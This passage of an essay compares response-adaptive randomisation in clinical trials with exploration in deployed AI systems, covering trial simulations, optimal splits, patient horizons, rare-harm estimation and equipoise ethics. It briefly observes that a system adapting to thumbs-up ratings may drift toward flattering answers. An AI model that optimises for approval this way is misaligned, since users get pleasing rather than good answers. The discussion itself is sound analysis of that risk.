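
Robertson and colleagues compare the 14% with the 7% that results from flipping a coin for each patient. But many trials, like Ware's, randomise in balanced blocks, which makes a large imbalance impossible. Compared with those trials, the whole 14% is due to Thompson's rule.

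The risk of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment also depends on how much the treatments differ in effectiveness. Thall and colleagues found that it was as high as 43% in some simulated cases. In Robertson and colleagues' 200-patient trials, once the better treatment's success rate passed about 40%, every adaptive rule tested was less likely than coin flipping to produce such an imbalance. So the risk is greatest when the treatments are similar, which is also when a patient loses least by getting the worse one.

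Trial size also matters. Under equal randomisation, a trial with 654 patients has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 35%, while one with 200 patients has only about a one-in-three chance. A 200-patient trial would therefore often be inconclusive even without RAR.

The urn does less well when most patients recover, although it looks safe in the table. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Rejoinder*, report that with 200 patients and success rates of 75% and 85%, it has about a 14% chance of a large imbalance towards the worse treatment. At these rates, most draws lead to a success, which adds another ball for whichever treatment was drawn. This matters for AI because approval rates of 80% or 90% are similarly high.

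### Splits that preserve power

Defenders of RAR reply that the critics mostly tested Thompson's rule and Thall and Wathen's generalisation of it. They say that other rules, which start by calculating the best split, keep the power of an equal split.

If the only aim is to detect a difference, the best plan is to make the variance as small as possible for a given number of patients. The better treatment's share is then

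$$\rho_{\text{Neyman}} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of one patient's outcome on treatment k. This is Neyman allocation, the same rule that would give B 54% of conversations if only accuracy mattered.

Rosenberger and colleagues (2001) instead fixed the variance, and with it the power, and looked for the split with the fewest expected failures. Adding a patient to treatment k brings 1 − p_k expected failures and lowers the variance by about p_k(1 − p_k)/N_k². At the best split, the failures per unit of variance removed must be the same for both treatments, or moving a few patients would help. Dividing one quantity by the other gives N_k²/p_k, so each group's size should be proportional to the square root of its success rate:

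$$\rho_{\text{Rosenberger}} = \frac{\sqrt{p_1}}{\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1}}.$$

This split always gives the better treatment more patients, whereas Neyman allocation does so only if the two success rates add up to less than 100%. Above that, the worse treatment has more variable results, so maximizing statistical power means giving that treatment to more patients.

| Success rates (worse, better) | Better treatment's share, Neyman | Better treatment's share, Rosenberger |
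| --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, 35% | 52% | 54% |
| 30%, 60% | 52% | 59% |
| 50%, 90% | 38% | 57% |
| 85%, 90% | 46% | 51% |

Nobody knows the success rates in advance, so an adaptive rule estimates them during the trial and shifts towards the corresponding split of patients between treatments. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations by Rosenberger and Hu (2004) in which one such rule always had at least as much statistical power as equal randomisation, with fewer treatment failures.

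Aiming for Rosenberger's split benefits patients only slightly, though. In Robertson and colleagues' simulation, rules that did so gave 61 expected successes in 200 patients, one more than assigning treatments by coin flip and four fewer than Thompson's rule. These rules preserve power largely because they stay close to an even split.

An exchange published in January 2026 supports this reading. Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, print a reply to Korn and Freidlin that three of them wrote in 2011, but which missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters. The reply compares rules by first finding how many patients each needs for 80% power, then counting the expected failures. With success rates of 20% and 35%, the results were:

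| Rule | Patients needed | Share on the better treatment | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed 1:1 split | 219 | 50% | 159 |
| Fixed 2:1 split favouring the better treatment | 240 | 67% | 168 |
| Thall and Wathen's rule | 218 | 68% | 152 |
| Hu and Zhang's rule | 210 | 57% | 150 |

The trial using Hu and Zhang's rule, which steers towards a chosen split, had nine fewer failures than the 1:1 design. But it also had nine fewer patients, and those patients would still need treatment somewhere. If they are left out of the comparison, the better split itself prevented only about two failures.

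Thall and Wathen's rule does surprisingly well here. It has about as much power as equal randomisation and assigns far more patients to the better treatment. But these results may overstate the rule's performance. In a commentary printed with the reply, Sofía Villar warns that standard tests can produce many false positives after this kind of rule, and notes that Korn and Freidlin did not report how many there were.

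Villar also lists assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's conclusion that RAR brings little or no benefit, including that a trial could not stop early and that the new treatment was never worse than the standard one. If the new treatment can be worse, a fixed 2:1 split in its favour may give two thirds of patients the worse treatment, while an adaptive rule can shift patients toward the standard one.

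Strongly favouring the treatment that is ahead usually makes estimates less precise, as critics argue, though defenders are right that some adaptive rules avoid this. No rule in these comparisons clearly gives patients most of the benefit they would get if the best treatment were already known while keeping all the statistical power of assigning patients equally. This fits the trade-off between regret and estimation error that Simchi-Levi and Wang proved for bandit problems.

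### Trials with several treatments

AI developers often choose among more than two behaviours, so trials with several treatments are a closer match. In these trials, researchers usually compare each new drug with the same control group, and a rule that assigns more patients to the leading drug can leave the control group too small.

*A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wathen and Thall, 2017) simulated trials of a control and four new drugs. One drug had a 40% success rate, and the control and the other three drugs had 20%. The first 50 patients were split equally, and the adaptive rules were used to assign the rest. A drug could be dropped early if it was very unlikely to beat the control by 20 percentage points. The "limited" rule in the table is Thompson's rule with each treatment's assignment probability kept between 10% and 90% before a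 final rescaling.

| Rule | Average number on the control (250 patients) | Average number on the best drug (250 patients) | Chance of selecting the best drug, 250 patients | Chance of selecting the best drug, 500 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson's rule | 23 | 152 | 44% | 53% |
| Limited Thompson's rule | 35 | 127 | 67% | 87% |
| Equal randomisation | 72 | 70 | 66% | 85% |

The minimum probability moved about 25 patients per trial away from the best drug, which meant about five fewer successes. In return, the chance of selecting that drug rose from 44% to 67%. Doubling the trial to 500 patients without the minimum raised it only to 53%, because most of the extra patients went to the drug already in the lead.

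The limited rule was less successful when the drugs' success rates differed in small steps. When the control had a success rate of 20% and the drugs had rates of 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, the rule selected the best drug in 61% of 250-patient trials, compared with 66% for equal randomisation and 40% for Thompson's rule. But it still gave the best drug to 86 patients, compared with 55 under equal randomisation.

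Researchers who run adaptive trials have adopted similar protections. Robertson and colleagues' *Rejoinder* describes six real trials that other statisticians consider successful. These trials typically began with a period of fixed randomisation (a burn-in) and kept the control group's share at least as large as under equal randomisation. They changed the odds of assignment to each treatment only after each group of patients, and could stop early.

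A burn-in stops the rule from reacting to the first few results. Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* that chance fluctuations can seriously harm a trial whose adaptation has too few limits. They suggest that a fixed design may be better for small trials. The ECMO trial had no burn-in, so the first baby's survival changed the second baby's odds of being assigned each treatment.

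### What 65 adaptive trials achieved

Practice has moved far from the urn design used in 1985. Of the 65 trials in Wilson and colleagues' review, 88% planned a burn-in, which typically used about a fifth of the patients. About half restricted the odds of assignment in some way, most often by fixing the control group's share.

The review's headline result is that trials enrolled, on average, 22% fewer patients than planned. This figure does not compare RAR with equal randomisation. A trial that stopped early for any reason would count as a saving, and 85% of the trials planned adaptations besides RAR, most commonly rules for stopping early. A trial with equal randomisation and the same stopping rules might have saved just as much.

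The average also comes from only 36 trials, and the median saving was 17%. One trial had a "saving" of 92% because the disease was so rare that the trial ended after enrolling four patients. Without that trial, the average would be about 19%. RAR alone can make a trial larger. In the *Rejoinder*, Robertson and colleagues discuss an example where outcomes varied equally across arms and RAR needed more patients than equal randomisation to reach the same power.

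Wilson and colleagues also report that no trial assigned more patients to the least effective treatment. This is based on 14 of the 64 sets of results. For most of the others the comparison did not apply, for instance because no treatment worked. The finding also depends on each trial's own conclusion about which treatment was best. If a trial had by chance assigned more patients to a worse treatment and then found that treatment to be the best, the review would have counted the trial as a success.

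These results are still evidence that adaptive trials can work in hospitals, including in emergency care. In a September 2026 editorial, Robertson and colleagues note that trials using RAR supplied pivotal evidence for the approval of lemborexant, an insomnia drug, and lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. They say the debate has begun to move from whether to use RAR to how and when. However, none of the 37 completed trials with a fixed set of treatments accounted for changes over time in its analysis, even though such changes can create false differences between treatments.

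### From trials to deployed systems

A deployed system that minimises regret is like a trial with very aggressive RAR and no end date. In the example with success rates of 90% and 85%, a regret-optimal system would use B in about 0.1% of a million conversations. Adaptive trials usually limit how far the odds can move, but a deployed system has no limits unless its developer adds them. Wathen and Thall's simulations suggest that even a simple limit can preserve much of the evidence while giving modestly more patients the worse treatment.

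The most important difference between a medical trial and a deployed AI system is the number of people. A trial with 654 patients and a 99-to-1 split would have six or seven patients on the worse treatment. With a million users, the same split gives the rarer behaviour, B, 10,000 uses, enough to measure its success rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. For an AI system, the loss of statistical power depends much less on the ratio between behaviours than on how many times the system uses the rarer one.

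For the same reason, the splits that preserve power in trials would be wasteful in deployment. Rosenberger's split would give B 49% of conversations and result in about 24,600 fewer successes per million. That split makes sense when patients are scarce and each must provide as much information as possible, but a developer with a million users can learn B's success rate from a small fraction of them. Relevant data are scarce in deployment too when the overseer is studying a very rare harm or a small group of users.

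Trials also tend to adapt to an outcome that matters in itself. The ECMO urn responded to survival, so every shift towards the leading treatment was meant to save lives. An AI system that responds to thumbs-up ratings may instead give more users flattering answers. Robertson and colleagues' simulation shows what patients can gain when a trial adapts to the right outcome. Those gains carry over to AI users only as far as their ratings reflect what is good for them.

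Delayed results make this harder. The ECMO doctors usually knew within days whether a baby would live. In Wilson and colleagues' review, the typical trial waited 56 days for its main outcome, and several investigators warned that RAR needs results to arrive quickly compared with new patients. An AI system gets ratings within seconds, but harm may take months to appear. The system can therefore almost abandon a behaviour, or adopt one almost everywhere, before anyone knows how much harm that behaviour does.

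A trial also ends with an analysis of the data, after which doctors choose a treatment and investigators stop assigning patients to the other one. Deployment has no final analysis, and an overseer may have a question at any time. Ware thought one advantage of his design was that it avoided a long period in which an occasional patient would get a treatment that already looked inferior. A system that explores at a low rate indefinitely creates that situation, although each user usually risks far less than a baby with failing lungs.

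The options being compared also change faster in AI than in medicine. ECMO in 1996 was similar enough to ECMO in 1985 for the early results to remain relevant. Cursor's coding assistant changes several times a day, so evidence about one version may be of little use in judging a version released a month later.

Finally, comparisons are much easier to restart in software than in medicine. After the ECMO urn trial, it took 11 years and two more trials to settle the question. A developer that has kept an old model version can randomise 3% of the next million requests to it and have 30,000 new observations, perhaps within a day. This weakens the case for constant exploration when overseers can wait for a question to come up and then answer it quickly. Restarting a comparison helps much less with harms that take months to develop, or with problems that nobody would think to look for without some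 current data.

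## How much exploration the future benefit can justify

Users who get a worse behaviour are worse off, while most of the benefit of trying it goes to people who use the system later. The amount of exploration worth doing therefore depends on how many later users will benefit from the results. Clinical trials raise the same problem. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton each published a way to choose a trial's size by its effect on everyone with the disease, including patients treated after the trial. The total number of these patients is called the patient horizon.

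*N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* uses two extreme cases to show why the horizon matters. If a trial enrols every patient there will ever be and splits them evenly, half get the ineffective treatment, the same share as if doctors had guessed without a trial. A trial does some good only if enough patients remain to benefit from its results.

### Anscombe's model

Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, set out the model. There are N people to treat and two treatments. The trial takes n pairs of people and gives each treatment to one person in every pair, chosen at random. The remaining N − 2n people all get whichever treatment did better. If the true gap between the treatments is Δ, the expected loss, compared with giving everyone the better one, is

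$$\text{loss} = n\Delta + (N-2n)\,\Delta\,P(\text{wrong choice}).$$

The first term is the loss to people in the trial, and the second is the loss to everyone else from choosing the wrong treatment for them. A larger trial increases the first and reduces the second.

In the running example, one behaviour succeeds 90% of the time and the other 85%. Suppose a developer knows that the gap is 5 points but not which behaviour is better. With n uses of each,

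$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt n}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{0.90\times0.10 + 0.85\times0.15} \approx 0.466,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The calculation assumes that results arrive at once, that users and behaviours stay the same, and that the developer never revisits the choice. Minimising the loss then gives:

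| Horizon | Best number of uses of each behaviour | Share of all users in the trial | Chance of the wrong choice | Total successes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 119 | 24% | 12% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 403 | 8% | 1.6% | 27 |
| 1 million | 1,120 | 0.2% | 1 in 6,100 | 64 |
| 1 billion | 2,260 | 0.0005% | 1 in 6 million | 122 |

Going from a million users to a billion only doubles the best size of the trial. A wrong choice does a thousand times as much harm with a thousand times as many users. But at these trial sizes, every 380 or so extra uses of each behaviour make a wrong choice about ten times less likely, so about 1,140 extra uses of each offset the greater harm. The growth in the best trial size is roughly logarithmic, like the growth in a regret-optimal system's use of a worse behaviour.

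### When nobody knows the size of the gap

A developer rarely knows the gap in advance. Colton's approach was to describe the uncertainty with a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ₀. Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference in outcome within a pair. Chernoff and Petkau give the best fixed number of pairs, which matches Colton's result exactly:

$$n = \frac{N}{3+\sqrt{9+4N\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2}}.$$

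For a large horizon, this is close to (σ/2σ₀)√N. With σ₀ at 5 points and σ at 0.466, the best trial uses each behaviour about 4,600 times for a million users and about 147,000 times for a billion, which is 32 times as many.

The answer changes so much because the gap might be tiny. A gap of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters to one user, but it adds up to a million successes over a billion conversations, and detecting it takes a very large trial. So a huge user base justifies only slightly more exploration if the developer already knows roughly how big the gap is. Otherwise it justifies much more, although the share of users in the trial still falls from 0.9% to 0.03%.

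Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, prove that the square-root rule holds for many kinds of outcome and many ways of valuing it. One of their examples is a vaccine trial among Navajo children, with a horizon of 108,000 children born over 20 years. The best design gives 3,162 children the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo, with more in the vaccine group because the vaccine looked better from the start. A simpler formula suggests a trial with about 870 more children, but using it raises the expected number of infections over the 20 years only from 416.9 to 417.4. A developer who gets the size of a trial moderately wrong may therefore lose little.

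If the population is small enough, it may be best not to run a trial. In a worked example from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, which also counts money, adopting the new treatment without a trial, based on existing beliefs, is the best decision when the population is below about 3,000 people.

### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

A developer can avoid guessing the gap by checking the results as they come in. Anscombe proposed a rule for when to stop. It uses the one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the two treatments were equally good. If nobody has a prior opinion about the treatments, the trial should stop once this value falls to half the share of the horizon already treated. With n uses of each behaviour, that means stopping when

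$$p \le \frac{n}{N}.$$

The rule requires strong evidence early, when many people can still benefit from a correct choice, and weaker evidence later. In the example with a million users, if the results exactly matched their averages, the trial would end after about 860 uses of each behaviour for a 5-point gap, and about 10,100 for a 1-point gap (90% versus 89%).

Chernoff and Petkau computed the best possible rule and found Anscombe's at least 94% as efficient in every case they tabulated. The expected loss grows as (log N)² under the best rule and as √N under the best trial of fixed size. If the whole population is split evenly and no option is ever chosen, the loss grows in proportion to N.

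This reasoning conflicts with the usual practice of applying one standard of proof to every trial. In *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017) show that early in a trial, the best threshold for p is close to the share of the horizon already treated, or about twice Anscombe's threshold. They compare it with the standard of a regulator that requires two successful trials, which they model as a threshold of 0.000625. For a common disease with a horizon of 100 million patients and a trial of 1,000, the model's threshold is 0.00001, so the regulator's standard is too lax. For a rare disease with a horizon of 100,000 and a trial of 100, the model's threshold is 0.001, so the regulator's standard is too strict.

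They also consider patients who stay outside the trial and get the standard treatment while it runs. A deployed system is in this position if it tries an alternative on a few users and gives everyone else the behaviour that looks best so far. If the alternative is better, everyone outside the trial loses by waiting. When most people are outside, the threshold for adopting the alternative roughly doubles, so weaker evidence is enough.

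Exploring very slowly protects users only if the current behaviour is better. If the alternative is better, the delay can do much more harm than the exploration could. Suppose a developer wants 1,120 uses of an alternative and tries it on 1% of requests, which takes 112,000 requests. If the alternative succeeds 90% of the time and the current behaviour 85%, the roughly 111,000 requests that use the current behaviour yield about 5,500 fewer successes than they would have with the alternative.

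### Rare diseases and small groups of users

Anscombe's model splits the people in a trial evenly between the two treatments. Berry and Eick (1995) compared even splits with adaptive allocation by counting benefits to patients inside and outside the trial. Adaptive allocation helps most when the trial includes a large share of everyone affected. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) makes a similar argument about rare diseases, where a trial that aims only to find the best treatment helps only the few patients left to treat afterwards.

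The earlier table shows how much the share matters. The evenly split trial itself loses about six successes per 1,000 people with a horizon of 1,000, but only about 0.06 per 1,000 with a horizon of a million. Adaptive allocation can reduce only this part of the loss, so it would make almost no difference for a million users.

Robertson and colleagues cite Berry and Eick's point that enlarging an adaptive trial to keep its statistical power may benefit the whole population more, even though the trial needs more patients to reach an answer.

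An AI system with a million users resembles the case of a common disease, but a small group of those users can resemble the case of a rare one. If 1% of users have kidney disease and respond differently from everyone else, the horizon for a question about them is 10,000. The best trial would then use each behaviour about 400 times and include 8% of the group. A developer has much more reason to adapt the odds within this group than across the whole user base.

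### The cost in harms of estimating a rare harm

Picking the behaviour with the higher success rate takes few users because successes and failures are both common. An overseer who wants to know how often a behaviour causes a rare harm has to wait for the harm to happen. If the expected number of cases is k, the actual number varies with a standard deviation of about √k. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is therefore

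$$r = \frac{\sqrt k}{k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{1}{r^2}.$$

To estimate the rate of harm to within 25%, an overseer needs to see about 16 cases, and to within 10%, about 100. These numbers are the same however rare the harm is, but rarer harms take more uses to observe. Seeing 16 cases takes about 160,000 uses if the harm follows one use in 10,000, and about 16 million if it follows one in a million. A larger user base makes the study possible but doesn't reduce the number of people harmed. An overseer who only wants to rule out a high rate of harm may see no cases if the behaviour is safe.

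Some of the 16 users harmed would also have been harmed under the current behaviour, so not all 16 cases are extra harm. If the current behaviour harms two people in 10,000 and the alternative harms one, then using the alternative 160,000 times harms 16 people, 16 fewer than the current behaviour would. The overseer runs the study because they don't know these rates beforehand.

Whether later users can repay the cost depends on what the overseer would do with the result. Suppose the current behaviour A is known to harm two people in 10,000. The alternative B is equally likely to harm one in 10,000 or four in 10,000. B is more dangerous on average, so without a study the overseer keeps A. A study uses B 40,000 times, and the overseer switches to B if it harms no more than eight people, the number A would be expected to harm. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that overseers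 detect every case.)

| | If B is safer | If B is more dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harms in the study | 4 | 16 |
| Expected harms if those users had got A | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that the overseer switches to B | 98% | 2% |
| Effect of switching, per million later users | 100 fewer harms | 200 more harms |

On average, the study causes two extra harms, then prevents about 47 for every million later users. It has prevented more harms than it caused once about 43,000 more people have used the system.

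If both behaviours were 100 times safer, the study would need 4 million uses to produce the same number of cases. It would still cause two extra harms on average, but it would take about 4.3 million later users to offset them. The rarer the harm, the more people must use the system afterwards to justify the study. If the harm is rare enough, a developer can't justify measuring it on live users, because too few people will ever use the system.

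A study helps later users only if its result might change the overseer's choice, so its size should depend on that choice. In the example, the overseer can make a good decision after an expected four harms if B is safer, but measuring B's harm rate to within 25% would take 16 harms.

### How long the horizon really is

A developer might take the horizon to be everyone who will ever use its products. That is usually far too many, because results stop mattering once something replaces the behaviours they describe. Jobjörnsson and Christensen allow for this by treating the horizon as random, ending when a new drug makes both of the old ones obsolete. Stallard and colleagues consider the case in which this is equally likely to happen after each patient. If the chance is 1 − λ, the expected horizon is

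$$N^* = \frac{1}{1-\lambda},$$

and the best trial grows with the square root of N*.

Developers can replace AI models quickly. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a day and its developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor does. Each version then handles about 208,000 requests. In principle, that is enough to run the 40,000-use study and then make up for the worse results during it. But if the harm takes a week to appear, the developer will have released about 34 versions by then, and the study's results can help only if they still apply to the current version.

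If the results have a 90% chance of staying valid after each update, the chance that they are still valid after 34 updates is about 3%. At 99%, it is about 71%. For slow harms, the case for exploration therefore depends heavily on how much of what overseers learn carries over from one version to the next.

Some lessons should carry over to later models better than others. In the medicine example, the next update could change how often the questioning reply contains a wrong dose, because that depends mostly on the model. How many people lose patience with the questions and take both medicines anyway depends largely on the people, so that finding could be useful for many later models. If the developer publishes it, other companies' users can also benefit. Exploration is therefore easier to justify when it tests a general claim about how people respond than when it measures the error rate of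 one version.

The result of a trial can affect the horizon. Jobjörnsson and Christensen point out that a greatly superior new treatment may be harder to improve on, so it may stay in use for longer. An assistant's way of replying could last for the same reason. Delays shorten the horizon, since people who use the system before the results are in can't benefit from them.

### The objection to adding up benefits

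All these calculations add up benefits and harms across people. Over a long enough horizon, small benefits to many users can therefore outweigh almost any harm to a few, whatever finite weight a developer gives that harm. Suppose exploration seriously harms 16 people and finds a behaviour that earns one more thumbs-up per 1,000 conversations. Over a billion conversations, that is a million more thumbs-up. If one serious harm counts as much as 10,000 thumbs-up, the total favours exploring. If it counts as much as 100,000, the total is against exploring over a billion conversations but favours it over two billion.

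Statisticians have long known of this problem. Jobjörnsson and Christensen report the common criticism that Anscombe's model neglects ethics. They acknowledge its "utilitarian flavour", since it values a unit of health equally whoever receives it, and describe this as a starting point that later models can change. Chernoff and Petkau added an ethical cost to the model in 1985. In the harm example, if an extra harm in the study counted ten times as much as one among later users, the study would need about 430,000 later users, instead of 43,000, for its benefit to outweigh its harm.

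Petkau (1987) instead required the trial to stop before it had used a fixed fraction of the horizon. This protects patients with a rare disease, but it does little for users of a large AI system, because the 40,000-use study takes only 4% of a million users and would take 0.004% of a billion. A limit on the number of people harmed, or on the risk to each person, would protect these users better.

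A developer could also count only benefits of the same kind as the harms, so that minor benefits can't offset serious harms. The harm example passes this test because its benefit is a reduction in the same kind of harm. As estimated before the study, each participant's risk rises by an average of about 1 in 20,000. For each of the remaining 960,000 users in a horizon of a million, the risk falls by about 1 in 21,000. Each person's gain is therefore about as large as each person's loss, and 24 times as many people gain.

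But the averages include the case where B is the more dangerous behaviour. The study then harms about eight extra people, and later users almost never benefit, because the overseer would have kept A without the study. The benefit comes entirely from the possibility that B is safer. Someone who accepts the gamble on behalf of all users can cite the odds before the study, but the eight people can reply that they did not accept it themselves. If nobody may impose certain risks on a user, whatever the total benefit, the horizon can determine how much exploration is worthwhile only among options without those risks.

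## Equipoise and the limits on giving someone a worse option

Under a rule in medical ethics, researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only while it is uncertain which treatment is better, a state known as equipoise. If the same rule applies to AI systems, it limits exploration no matter how many later users would benefit. But writers on research ethics disagree about whose uncertainty counts, and the answer determines whether a trial can continue after its first results.

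### Individual and clinical equipoise

The law professor Charles Fried brought the term "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974. In *Equipoise* (2020), the philosopher Alex John London explains that Fried thought doctors owe each patient "unqualified fidelity" to that patient's health. A doctor may therefore leave the choice of treatment to chance only in individual equipoise, which means the doctor personally judges that the treatments have equal expected benefit.

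Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, instead proposed clinical equipoise, which exists while expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. Investigators may have a firm preference, as long as they recognise that competent colleagues prefer the other treatment. Freedman also required that the trial be able to settle the disagreement.

Suppose two doctors join a trial of treatments A and B (the numbers are invented). One has no preference. The other has already treated 40 patients with each, of whom 20 recovered on A and 30 on B. In the trial, ten patients receive each treatment, and seven recover on A and five on B. If both doctors update their beliefs with the Beta calculation behind Thompson's rule, the first becomes 81% sure that A is better, while the second goes from 99% to 95% sure that B is better.

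By Fried's standard, neither doctor may randomize the next patient, because the first has to give A and the second has to give B. By Freedman's standard, the trial can continue, because informed doctors still disagree and the results are too weak to change that. If 70% of patients kept recovering on A and 50% on B, the second doctor would have to see about 40 more patients on each before rating the treatments equal. Clinical equipoise ends only when the evidence is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew it would still choose B.

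Freedman argues that individual equipoise makes trials almost impossible to run. Each pair of patients contributes as much to the final result as any other, so an investigator who has qualms about enrolling the last pair should have had them after the first. Hiding the results from doctors doesn't help, because doctors have a duty to find out whatever matters for a patient's treatment. Freedman compares agreeing not to see the results with failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

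London adds that individual equipoise allows the least useful trials. If good evidence already shows that two treatments work equally well, every doctor is indifferent between them, and a trial could finish without anyone learning anything.

### Saxman's objection to shifting the odds

After the first 20 patients in the example, Thompson's rule would assign the next patient to treatment A with 81% probability. Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher, argued in 2015 that this is wrong. *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2018) sets out the reasoning. The trial starts with equal odds because nobody knows which treatment is better. Researchers then move the odds towards A because the results favour it, so they now regard B as probably worse. Yet they keep assigning some patients to B, despite what Saxman calls an "increasing statistical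 probability that it will prove to be inferior", and those patients don't benefit from having had a lower chance of getting it.

The objection depends on a distinction between individual and collective ethics, which Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, traces to the statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz. Individual ethics means doing what is best for each patient at the moment of treatment, while collective ethics means doing what brings the greatest total benefit to the group. Supporters of response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) often say it serves individual ethics, because fewer trial participants get the worse treatment. Sim replies that this is still an argument about total benefit, since most patients gain while a few get a treatment that the data suggest is worse. He quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who thought that when the data favour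 treatment A, a doctor guided by individual ethics must give it to the next patient "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

This is a good reply to anyone who defends RAR on grounds of individual ethics, but it counts even more strongly against equal randomisation, which gives the next patient a lower chance of recovery than RAR does. The undecided doctor estimates that 67% of patients recover on A and 50% on B. On those estimates, the next patient's chance is 67% if the doctor gives A, 63% under Thompson's rule and 58% under equal randomisation.

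Sim defends fixed odds in two ways. First, early results may be too weak to count as evidence until a planned analysis. Second, a convincing analysis would lead researchers to stop the trial, which protects every later patient. The first defence is hard to combine with individual equipoise because, by Freedman's argument about the laboratory, a doctor who has to act on any evidence can't avoid that duty by waiting to look at the results. So under individual equipoise, Saxman's objection rules out almost all randomised trials, whether or not their odds change.

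Sim also asks why some evidence should be strong enough to change the odds but not strong enough to stop the trial. Individual equipoise provides no answer, but under clinical equipoise researchers can change the odds while experts still disagree and stop the trial once the experts agree.

### The case for equal randomisation

In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, Hey and Kimmelman (2015) argue that the ethical advantage claimed for RAR does not hold in two-arm trials or early-phase research. They describe equal randomisation as the default and most efficient method. If RAR needs more patients to answer the same question, its benefit to participants has to be weighed against the need to enrol those additional patients.

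The journal *Clinical Trials* published several replies, and Sim reports points from most of them. J. Jack Lee favoured RAR because fixed odds make no use of information that matters for participants' welfare. Donald Berry argued that a 4-to-1 split can need fewer patients than an even one when a trial has to measure both safety and effectiveness. Sim answers that this supports unequal odds, which researchers could fix in advance, rather than odds that change. Marc Buyse pointed out that the odds may move toward the treatment that the final result shows to be worse, so that most participants receive it. Steven Joffe and Susan Ellenberg warned that patients who learn they are on the less favoured treatment may drop out.

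Sim adds that the larger size of an adaptive trial could put a greater number of patients on the worse treatment, even if it is a smaller share of the total. Unequal odds alone can't have this effect. Let N₁ be the number of patients on the better treatment, N₀ the number on the worse one, and v₁ and v₀ the variances of a single patient's outcome. To keep the variance of the measured difference at a fixed value V, a trial needs

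$$N_0 = \frac{v_0}{V - v_1/N_1}.$$

As N₁ grows, the denominator grows and N₀ falls. In the earlier comparison, the 9-to-1 split needed 513 patients instead of 200 for the same precision, but it put only about 51 on the worse treatment instead of 100. Sim's problem can still arise when the odds move the wrong way by chance, or when researchers need extra patients to correct the analysis for the adaptation. So the case for equal randomisation depends on how a particular rule performs, and the simulation results differed between rules.

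In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry notes that critics have called him unethical for adapting Thompson's method to real trials. He finds this ironic because Thompson's own motive was ethical.

### London's principles

London defends RAR against Saxman by testing it against five principles:

- **Social value:** research must be likely to produce information that improves treatment.
- **Concern for welfare:** nobody may knowingly give a person an option that is known or credibly believed to be worse than another available one.
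- **No impermissible gambles:** if giving someone an option outright would be wrong, so is including it among the options that chance might give them, at any probability.
- **Equal regard:** researchers may not show less concern for some participants in order to advance science or help others.
- **Rational expectation:** it is rational for a participant to prefer the design that offers the better chance of getting the superior treatment.

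Saxman seems to object that the last principle conflicts with the ban on impermissible gambles. If B is probably worse than A, a small chance of getting B is better than a large one, but still worse than getting A for certain.

London argues from what happens outside a trial, where a patient may see a doctor who prefers treatment A or one who prefers B, depending on who is on duty. If both doctors are competent and informed, neither wrongs the patient by prescribing what they think best, so both treatments are admissible for that patient. And if it is permissible to give B with certainty, it is also permissible to give it with a probability of 50%, 19% or 1%. Assigning treatments this way is also consistent with concern for welfare, because each participant gets a treatment that at least one informed group of experts considers best for them.

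On this view, the odds in an adaptive trial represent how experts would be split in an ideal health system, where they change their recommendations as evidence arrives. The odds don't represent anyone's belief that A is better. If 81% of experts would now recommend A, a patient assigned to a doctor at random has an 81% chance of getting A. B remains admissible as long as responsible experts still recommend it.

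One could object that the experts' opinions can be averaged into a single opinion, which would favour A as soon as the odds moved, and Saxman's objection would return. London replies that an averaged opinion can be irrational in ways that no expert is. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that A is better for a patient in New York, and 90% sure that it is hot in Beijing. Another gives these claims probabilities of 30% and 10%. Both know that the weather is irrelevant to the treatment. Averaging them with equal weight gives a 60% probability that A is better. If it then turns out to be cool in Beijing, the standard rules of probability give more weight to the second expert, who predicted the weather better, and the averaged probability falls to 36%. A doctor who followed the average would therefore switch the patient to B because of the weather in Beijing.

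London also argues that diversity has a value of its own. A medical community that quickly adopts whichever treatment is ahead will sometimes settle on the wrong one because of a chance result. The same argument applies to learning systems that minimise regret, which can also drop an option after weak early results.

The argument shows that changing the odds is permissible, but Sim asks why researchers should change them at all if the original odds were also acceptable. London's reason is that changing them gives participants a better chance of getting the treatment that turns out best. This favours RAR only if the rule delivers that benefit, which is a statistical question.

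The odds also need not match the shares of real experts who recommend each treatment. If half the experts in the earlier example resembled the undecided doctor and half resembled the one who favours B, only 50% would now recommend A, while Thompson's rule would assign A 81% of the time. London recognises that designers should build the views of both enthusiasts and sceptics into the trial. But the ethical conclusion doesn't require an exact match, because any odds between two admissible treatments are acceptable.

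### The 2026 exchange

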